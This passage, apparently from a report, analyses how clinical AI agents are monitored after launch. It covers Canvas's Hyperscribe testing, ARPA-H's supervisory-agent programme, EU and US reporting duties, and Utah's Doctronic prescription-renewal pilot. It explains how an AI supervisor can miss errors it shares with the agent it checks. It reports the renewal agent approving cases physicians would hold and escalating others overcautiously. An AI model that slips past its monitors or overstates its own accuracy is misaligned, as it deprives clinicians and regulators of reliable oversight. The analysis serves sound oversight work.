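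These logs help engineers find where an error began. One clinician complained that when a patient described her father's psychiatric problems, Hyperscribe recorded them as hers. Engineers traced such errors to the stage that lists actions, rewrote its prompt to distinguish patients, clinicians and relatives, and switched to speech-recognition software that was better at telling speakers apart. Canvas received only two more complaints of this kind.

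Canvas uses clinicians' comments, their scoring criteria, technical data such as delays and failures, and costs. Before it releases a change, it tests the new version on 823 cases, 736 of them from real visits. Two clinicians wrote separate scoring criteria for each case. The whole effort took 20 clinicians 919 hours, and testing each version costs about $3,600 in computing.

| Version tested | Median score |
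|---|---|
| Starting point | 84.0% |
| New prompts and guardrails | 83.9% |
| More structured data fields | 83.6% |
| Detection of actions by section of the note | 83.3% |
| Newer underlying models | 94.7% |
| Smaller models for simple stages | 94.8% |
| Shorter prompts | 94.3% |

The median rose from 84% to about 95% over the seven versions, but almost all of the gain came in one step, when Canvas moved to newer models. Three earlier rounds of engineering had left the median slightly lower. The tests were useful partly because they showed this, and they also let Canvas cut its computing costs by an estimated 20–30% without a measurable loss of quality.

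Clinicians reported problems that the test cases did not reveal. Some users could not stop a recording after pausing it, so Canvas redesigned the controls. Between September and December 2025, the share of comments reporting errors fell from 79% to 30%, and the share containing praise rose from 14% to 45%. There were only 107 comments, and the monthly percentages are consistent with as few as 14 in September and 20 in December. The comments came from early adopters, who may be unusually enthusiastic. Without the number of visits, the shares also can't show how often Hyperscribe made mistakes.

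Canvas evaluated its own product. Four of the nine researchers, including the lead author, work there, and the company has an interest in showing that its process works. The results are good evidence that a company can run such a process, but an outside group would need to confirm that quality improved.

A similar set of test cases would be harder to build for the blood-pressure agent, whose only decisions are about treatment. Canvas's reviewers found treatment decisions, including medication changes, especially difficult to turn into scoring criteria. Tests before release also can't replace the power to restrict an agent. Shah and colleagues give the example of one patient's data contaminating another's, with the cause unclear, as an issue that needs extended research. A clinic should restrict an agent with that fault at once, because finding the cause may take weeks.

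### ADVOCATE and supervisory agents

The US government is funding agents that would do more on their own than Hyperscribe or the blood-pressure agent. ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds ambitious health research, runs a programme called ADVOCATE for patients who have heart failure or have had a heart attack. The agents would arrange appointments, advise on diet and exercise, write and change prescriptions, and call in a clinician when necessary. ADVOCATE also includes a supervisory AI agent that monitors the others after launch.

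Full proposals were due on 1 April 2026, according to NJIT's *ARPA-H*, a funding notice. ARPA-H has since chosen these teams:

| Team | Task |
|---|---|
| Atman Health | A voice-based agent built on an evidence-based decision engine |
| Tempus AI | An extension of its existing patient app, Olivia, with continuous monitoring |
| Updoc | An agent whose every proposed action must pass rules written by clinicians |
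| Stanford University | The supervisory agent |
| Duke University | Testing across five health systems and rural sites |
| Kaiser Permanente | Deployment across 21 medical centres and more than 260 clinics, including shadow mode and randomised trials |

The programme will last four years and cost $62.7 million, with up to $33.7 million in the first year. The patient-facing teams must apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 24 months of receiving their contracts, so their deadline is in 2028. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently.

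Stanford's supervisor will work in three stages, each needing more computing than the last. It will pick out unusual cases, screen them with fixed rules, and then have an auditing agent research the doubtful ones and give its reasons for each claim. The first two stages limit the computing needed, but an error that looks ordinary and breaks no rule could pass without reaching the third.

The main argument for having a machine supervise an agent is that it can check more outputs, and sooner, than clinicians can. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 coaching conversations, argues that occasional checks by clinicians will miss important failures and that checking every message would exhaust them. A supervisory agent could examine all 6,000 of the blood-pressure agent's monthly recommendations and stop a dangerous one before a patient takes the medicine.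 The random review of 300 approvals would usually find it weeks later, if at all.

The main objection is that the two agents may make the same mistakes. Suppose the blood-pressure agent makes 300 wrong recommendations in a month and its supervisor catches 90% of errors in testing. The clinics would expect the supervisor to miss 30. But if 100 of the 300 come from a gap in knowledge that both models share, it will miss all of those and 20 of the other 200, for a total of 120. Test cases based on ordinary errors would not reveal the problem. Fang and colleagues found such shared errors in the brain-scan software described earlier.

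Even a supervisor from a different vendor can make the same mistake as the agent if both read the same outdated potassium result. Fixed rules help because a program that blocks any increase in lisinopril without a potassium test from the past 90 days will do so however persuasive the agent's reasoning is. *ClinGuard* (2026) proposes a supervisory layer of such rules outside the model. This layer should behave the same way at every clinic, but it is a proof of concept on past records, and there is no evidence yet that it makes care safer. Rules also cover only the dangers someone thought of, so the clinics would still need the random review of approvals.

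### Duties in the European Union

In the EU, an agent that recommends treatment usually counts as a medical device, so its maker must monitor it under the Medical Device Regulation. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Most software that guides treatment needs this assessment.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* gives the new date for medical devices as 2 August 2028, a year later than before. For stand-alone high-risk uses, such as setting priorities for emergency calls, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* cites the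 AI Act's new Article 113 for both dates.

The postponed duties include those in Articles 12, 19 and 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in a later chapter but also concern high-risk systems, so device makers will probably have until the same date to comply with them, though they should check this with a lawyer. The table lists the AI Act duties as adopted in 2024, then those in the device regulation.

| Rule | Who has the duty | What they must do |
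|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Provider (the company that sells the system) | Build the system to log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can spot risks and monitor it |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Article 26 | Deployer (the clinic or hospital) | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities if the system may present a risk. Report serious incidents immediately |
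| Article 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, following a written plan |
| Article 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days, or 10 after a death. For medical devices, this covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law |
| Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer | Monitor the device after sale. Report serious incidents within 15 days, deaths and unexpected serious deterioration within 10, and serious public health threats within 2. Report significant increases in less serious incidents |

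If a patient dies after a wrong dose, the manufacturer must report the death under the device regulation within ten days of learning of the incident. A clinic that takes a month to tell the manufacturer delays the report by a month. The manufacturer must also report statistically significant increases in less serious incidents. This duty is the closest the law comes to requiring a control chart, because the manufacturer has to decide in advance how it will recognise such an increase.

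Article 12 does not list the clinical details that a log needs. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* interprets it as covering versions, inputs, outputs, times, overrides and adverse events, which is close to the decision log described earlier. Six months is too short for monitoring, because a clinic that deleted its logs after that time could not compare one winter with the one before.

The Omnibus lets the European Commission waive specific AI Act requirements where the device rules already give equal protection. Taylor Wessing says manufacturers must otherwise comply with both sets of rules.

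Several kinds of agent fall outside the high-risk duties. An agent that only books appointments or handles billing usually has no medical purpose. A general chatbot may have to do little more than disclose that it is an AI, but the same model becomes a regulated device when a company sells it to advise on individual patients. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude parts of a device that only add convenience or efficiency. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that anyone who puts a general model on the market under their own name for a medical purpose takes on the provider's duties, even if the original developer refuses to supply the necessary documents. This could include clinics that build their own agents.

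### Duties in the United States

US reporting duties depend on whether the agent is a medical device under federal law. If it is, the manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA within 30 days of learning about them, or within five working days if it must act to prevent substantial harm to the public. Hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. Doctors' offices are exempt, so reporting would be voluntary for many clinics like the twenty in the example.

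A manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future changes to a device, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This suits planned adjustments to a prompt or threshold better than a switch to a new language model, because the manufacturer may have to describe a model that doesn't exist yet. Nearly all of Hyperscribe's improvement came from switching models.

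The FDA has not settled how manufacturers should monitor the performance of AI devices in use. In September 2025 it asked for public comments on how to measure that performance in real conditions and detect drift, but the request created no new duties. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, said in ARPA-H's announcement that efforts like ADVOCATE would be critical as the FDA considers continuous monitoring of autonomous clinical AI.

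FDA clearance is also weak evidence that a device benefits patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the cleared devices to registered prospective trials. The search may have missed some trials, but a clinic that buys a cleared device should still assume that it will have to measure the device's effect on its own patients.

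Federal law doesn't treat many clinical tools as devices. It exempts software that advises health professionals if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and it doesn't analyse medical images or signals. The blood-pressure agent arguably qualifies while clinicians approve every change, but it would no longer qualify if it began to change doses alone or advise patients directly. The exemption depends on whether clinicians *can* check the advice, but a clinician who approves a change after nine seconds may not have checked it.

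Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals used as decision support without FDA clearance and with only their own oversight. An outside study found that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis.

The most relevant national guidance for such tools is voluntary. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and health-system group, published joint guidance on responsible use. They ask hospitals to monitor AI tools in proportion to their risk and to report safety events confidentially, so that other hospitals can learn from them. States can add binding conditions, as Utah did for its prescription-renewal pilot.

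### How often hospitals monitor

The best available figure is still from the national survey mentioned at the start, in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI. A hospital could say it monitored its AI even if it checked accuracy only once a year. *Rethinking AI in Medical Imaging* (2026) claims that most health systems can't detect when an AI tool gets worse, but it doesn't provide its own count.

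*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies described a formal way for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. Yesil does not name the review, so readers can't check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as formal oversight.

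Twelve studies are too few to support Yesil's conclusion that human oversight vanishes once the software goes live, and a project may have had oversight that its published study didn't mention. Even if the studies were a random sample and their reports were complete, finding no formal oversight in any of them would be compatible with formal oversight in up to 22% of deployments. Stanford and Canvas both collect clinicians' feedback after launch and have published what they did with it.

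None of these sources measures whether hospitals act on what their monitoring finds. Researchers could ask each hospital in a survey when its last alarm occurred, who responded and whether the agent's permissions changed. Hospitals that have a monitoring policy but don't carry it out would find those questions much harder to answer than a question about whether they monitor at all.

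## A public test of monitoring in Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

In Utah, an AI agent developed by Doctronic helps renew prescriptions. Doctronic also runs a medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. The state has published its contract with the company, some results and much of its reasoning, so outsiders can check how well the monitoring works.

*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) sets out the pilot's rules. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. A patient confirms her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The agent checks Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, for a more recent prescription with a different dose. It then asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses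 or new medicines. If her answers fit the guidelines, the agent recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it escalates the case to a physician. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can also refer it to a physician.

The agreement lists 192 medicines, including lisinopril, vitamin E and blood thinners. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* later gave the number as 191. Unlike the hypothetical blood-pressure agent, Doctronic's agent can't change a dose. It also can't start a new treatment or renew controlled substances.

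### Three phases of review

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | Measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | Approval rate, agreement with physicians, technical success |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards | How often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases each quarter | Patient satisfaction, time taken |

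Phase one corresponds to level A2 in the scheme described at the start, because a physician authorises each prescription. From phase two, the agent would act alone, which corresponds to level A3.

Sources disagree about whether physicians must review the first 250 prescriptions in total or the first 250 in each class of medicine. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, reported that the count applied to each class, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives a similar account. But the agreement refers to "the first 250 patients processed through the system" and sets no separate count for each class. Michelle Mello, a health law professor, reads it the same way in Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The medicine list has nine classes, so a separate count for each could require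 nine times as many reviews. The Office can amend the rule in writing, so the count in use today may be different.

The pilot still seems to be in phase one, which covers the first 250 patients. In October 2026, the Hungarian news site Origo reported in *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) that a physician had to approve every recommended renewal. This is a distant source, but it matches the state's earlier statements. Doctronic had already received 2,317 requests by the end of September, but the pilot may count only patients who get a renewal. Fewer than 600 requests led to renewals, and 250 patients with two or three renewals each could account for them. The state may also have extended the phase or adopted the count by class.

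A more serious weakness of the original rules is that the agent moves to the next phase after a certain number of patients, whatever its results. The agreement lists how often the agent agrees with physicians as a benchmark but sets no minimum rate. The Office can end the agreement at any time, including for poor results, but it would have to decide what counts as poor after seeing them.

Doctronic owes the state a monthly report on:

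- how many requests the agent accepted and denied
- how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed
- trends that its physicians have noticed
- excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases, without patients' identities
- complaints, and any harm from a renewal that the company learns of.

Reporting separate agreement rates for accepted and denied requests is a good choice, because the two kinds of disagreement have very different consequences. But the reports aren't required to include requests that patients abandon halfway.

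### The May 2026 results

The state released its first detailed results after about five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and considered 69% of the escalations appropriate.

| Agent's decision | Share of all cases | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
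|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 72% | 65.5% | 6.5% |
| Escalated | 28% | 19.3% | 8.7% |
| Total | 100% | 84.8% | 15.2% |

The last two columns are also shares of all cases, so agreement over all cases was about 85%. More than half of the disagreements were over escalations that the physician thought were overcautious. The Office welcomed this caution in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. That seems right, although an unnecessary escalation can delay a patient's medicine.

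The 6.5% matters more for safety, because in these cases the agent recommended a renewal when the physician wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. Physicians thought a renewal should wait in 25.8% of all cases, which includes this 6.5% and the 19.3% that the agent rightly escalated. The agent therefore missed a quarter of the cases that physicians would have held. In phase two, such cases would go straight to the pharmacy.

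If the agent handled 1,000 cases a month in phase three and performed as it did in May, it would renew about 65 prescriptions a month that a physician would have held back. A review of 5–10% of renewals would find between three and six of them, and the rest would go unreviewed.

TechTarget reports only percentages, and their precision depends on the number of cases. If there were 200 cases, the agent would have recommended 144 renewals, and the 95% interval for the 91% agreement rate would run from about 85% to 95%.

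### The company's 97% and the later data

Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Nonalgorithmic repeats the 97% figure without explaining how the company calculated it. The May results can't produce that figure, because agreement over all cases would have been 93.5% even if every escalation counted as correct.

The company may have used later cases in which the agent did better. It may also have counted a disagreement only when the physician thought a renewal was unsafe, not when they wanted more information. Either would be legitimate if the company explained it. Until it does, the 97% shouldn't be taken as an improvement on 91% or 85%.

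The Utah Investigative Journalism Project later obtained data that Doctronic had reported to the state, and the public radio station KUER published them in an article on 22 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's account of the article, Doctronic received 2,317 refill requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over safety.

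The AI therefore completed at most 26% of requests. In May, 65.5% of cases had ended with a recommended renewal and a physician's agreement. At that rate, 2,317 requests would have produced about 1,520 renewals. The two figures most likely have different denominators. Many people may have failed the identity check, asked for a medicine that isn't on the list or given up partway, and the May "cases" may have excluded them. The approval rate may also have fallen over the summer. A breakdown of the 1,700 or more requests that the AI didn't complete would show why the figures differ and how many patients found another way to get their medicine, which matters for a pilot meant to improve access.

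If physicians reviewed about 600 renewals, the 13 safety flags amount to about 2%. If they reviewed about 430, the flags would amount to 3%, so the 97% could be the share of renewals without a flag, but that is a guess. The true number of unsafe renewals may be higher, because a case counted only if both physicians objected. If each physician independently spots 80% of unsafe renewals, both will spot only 64%, and 13 flags would correspond to about 20 unsafe renewals. However, requiring two objections also removes many false alarms.

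### Why the 99.2% was a poor prediction

Before launch, Doctronic told the state that its AI's treatment plans had matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, a figure from a study whose authors include both of the company's founders. The closest figure from the pilot is physicians' 91% agreement with the renewals the AI recommended. The 9% disagreement rate is about 11 times the 0.8% in the study.

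The study measured a different task, so this doesn't mean that the agent got worse. Urgent-care patients usually have a new problem, such as a cough, that the clinician has to diagnose and treat. For a renewal, the diagnosis and treatment already exist, and the question is whether anything has changed that makes the medicine unsafe. The answer may depend on a kidney test from last month, which the patient may not know about.

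The study's definition of a match also seems to have been generous. The AI's leading diagnosis agreed with the clinician's in only 405 of the 500 cases (81%), yet its treatment plan failed to match in just four. So in at least 91 cases, the study counted the plans as matching even though the diagnoses differed. This can be reasonable, because rest and fluids suit many illnesses. But a measure that usually counts plans as matching despite different diagnoses is unlikely to detect the small changes in a patient's health that make a renewal unsafe.

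Correcting for case mix can't fix the prediction, because the correction requires a pre-launch result for each kind of renewal. Doctronic could have obtained these results by running the agent in shadow mode on a few hundred real renewal requests, followed by a blinded review. Phase one provides some of this evidence, but the state agreed to the later phases before it was available.

### Who reviews the renewals

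Doctronic's own physicians carry out the reviews described in the agreement. They know the system and are immediately available, but their employer benefits if they agree with the AI. They also see the AI's recommendation first, which makes automation bias more likely.

In the May results, physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If the agent never asked about dizziness, the physician may not know that the patient has been fainting. A high agreement rate could therefore mean that both missed the same fact. The pilot agreement requires reviewers to assess the accuracy of the agent's history-taking, but they can't do this well from the history alone. Phoning a random sample of patients and taking their histories again would be a much better test.

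According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Mello objected that there were no plans for an independent evaluation after deployment. The state has since recruited ten volunteer clinicians to review the company's data. They are more independent than Doctronic's physicians, and their workload is manageable. If two volunteers each spent five minutes on every one of 600 renewals, the reviews would take 100 hours, or ten hours per volunteer if all ten shared the work equally. But the volunteers began only after months of use, and a state that wants to rely on such reviews for years should probably pay for them.

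### Missing records and unreported harm

Surescripts can show which medicines a patient has been getting, but not their kidney function, blood pressure or doctor's notes. In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepts that this is a real limitation and acknowledges that full records are most useful for managing chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

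The Office gives several reasons for allowing renewals without them. Pharmacists in most states can already provide an emergency refill from dispensing records alone, telehealth doctors often renew medicines for patients whose records they can't see, and busy clinics approve many renewals with little individual review. The Office also cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement would exclude some of the people the pilot is meant to help. Patients who run out of medicine can also come to harm.

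These are good arguments against holding the AI to a standard that other services don't meet, but they are weaker as evidence that the renewals are safe. An emergency refill in Utah covers 30 days or the amount last dispensed, and the pharmacist often knows the patient. The Office concedes that the comparison is not a complete defence.

The medicine list seems to contradict its other main argument, that the list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The list includes lisinopril and spironolactone, which can both raise potassium, and the thyroid medicine levothyroxine, whose dose depends on blood tests. In a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article that Nonalgorithmic quotes, Jaiswal and colleagues point out that the agent's escalation rules can't make up for missing test results: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." If a patient on lisinopril had a high potassium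 result last week and nobody has told her, the agent could ask her all its questions and still recommend a renewal.

The state would probably not hear about the harm either. Doctronic has to report harm it "becomes aware" of, but the agreement does not require it to contact patients after a renewal. A hospital that admits someone with high potassium has little reason to tell the company. Patients who return for another renewal answer questions about side effects, but those who were seriously harmed may not come back.

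About three months into the pilot, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as posing no more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. An outside security test found possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse, though the Office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

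By the rule of three, 600 renewals without harm would rule out a harm rate above 1 in 200, but only if the company had learned of every case of harm. The result would also apply only to renewals that a physician had approved, and nobody has observed what happens to patients when the agent acts alone.

The Office and Doctronic agreed to start with basic safety measures and leave most measures of benefit, such as effects on public health, for later phases. Concentrating on safety first is sensible, but the pilot needs outcome data from phase one as a baseline. If 3% of patients were hospitalized within 90 days of a renewal in phase two, nobody could tell whether removing the physician's approval had made a difference without the same figure from phase one. The state could still collect the phase-one data from insurance claims for the patients already treated.

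### The medical board's objections

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which helps regulate doctors, heard about the pilot only after it had begun. In a letter dated 20 April 2026, the board complained about this and asked the state to suspend the programme (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). EMARKETER's *Utah state medical board sounds alarm on AI prescription pilot* reports that 11 clinicians signed the letter. The board mainly argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor checks for side effects and new drug interactions and may adjust the dose. Its chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that he often finds a patient's situation has changed after six months.

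The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) refused to suspend the pilot and said that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill. It also denied any financial interest in the company and described the agreement as a controlled test. The law firm Hooper Lundy quotes the Office's finding that the platform was "operating safely at the standard of care".

The physician's approval is a good reason not to stop phase one, because it should catch many of the agent's mistakes before they reach patients. The board's objection to the later phases still stands, because they would remove that approval. A few months of company reports are too little evidence for the claim about the standard of care. The board's complaint about consultation also seems justified. Although the state's professional licensing division had signed the agreement, consulting the board would have let its doctors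 raise their concerns about particular medicines before launch.

Adam Oskowitz, a physician and co-founder of Doctronic, told Politico that the agent makes more checks than a typical visit and is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", as Becker's Hospital Review reports. It is plausible that the agent makes more checks, since many renewals involve no conversation with the patient, but no published result supports the claim about safety. The company has malpractice insurance for the AI. Its executives wouldn't tell reporters whether it had sought permission from the FDA, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, as Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports, so most of the oversight falls to the state.

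### What the state changed

In the May memo, the Office recommended a compromise on patient records. On a patient's first or second visit, Doctronic would have to either ask permission to retrieve her records or offer her a free video appointment. She could decline both, but Doctronic would record the reason.

This could improve the monitoring as well as the care. Suppose that physicians object to 9% of recommended renewals without records and 14% with them. The extra objections would suggest how many problems the agent currently can't detect. Patients who share their records may be sicker than those who don't, so the comparison would have to allow for that.

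The Office also proposed new rules for the medicines that had worried members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards:

| Medicine | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar drugs for heart rhythm | Remove from the list |
| The blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel | Questions about bleeding, recent drugs and procedures before each renewal, with any "yes" going to a physician. Current laboratory results on file, a physician visit at about 90 days and a review twice a year after that |
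| The steroids prednisone and methylprednisolone | No automatic renewal of short courses. For long-term prednisone, a physician visit at 60 days and then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone, for blood pressure | A blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill, and a physician visit at 90 days |

The Office proposed no similar rule for lisinopril or spironolactone.

The memo also called for changes to Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company couldn't be liable for malpractice and capped most claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office wanted the malpractice clause removed and the cap lifted for renewals in the pilot. It is unclear which of these changes, if any, Doctronic has made. Jaiswal and colleagues reported on 31 August that the terms still capped damages, though they may have read an earlier version. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne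 Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported in November that the state had kept the pilot and dropped two drugs from the list.

Utah has been more careful with its newer pilots, which Stevens (2026) reported on in October in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. In one, Nolla Health uses AI to prescribe acne creams and gels, which carry much less risk than blood thinners. Nolla met the medical board before its launch, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. After the first two stages, physicians will check at least 10% of its prescriptions each month, twice the minimum for Doctronic. In another, August AI will renew prescriptions for long-term conditions, as Doctronic does, but it needs written approval from regulators before it can reduce human oversight. Doctronic's original agreement let it reduce oversight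 after 250 patients.
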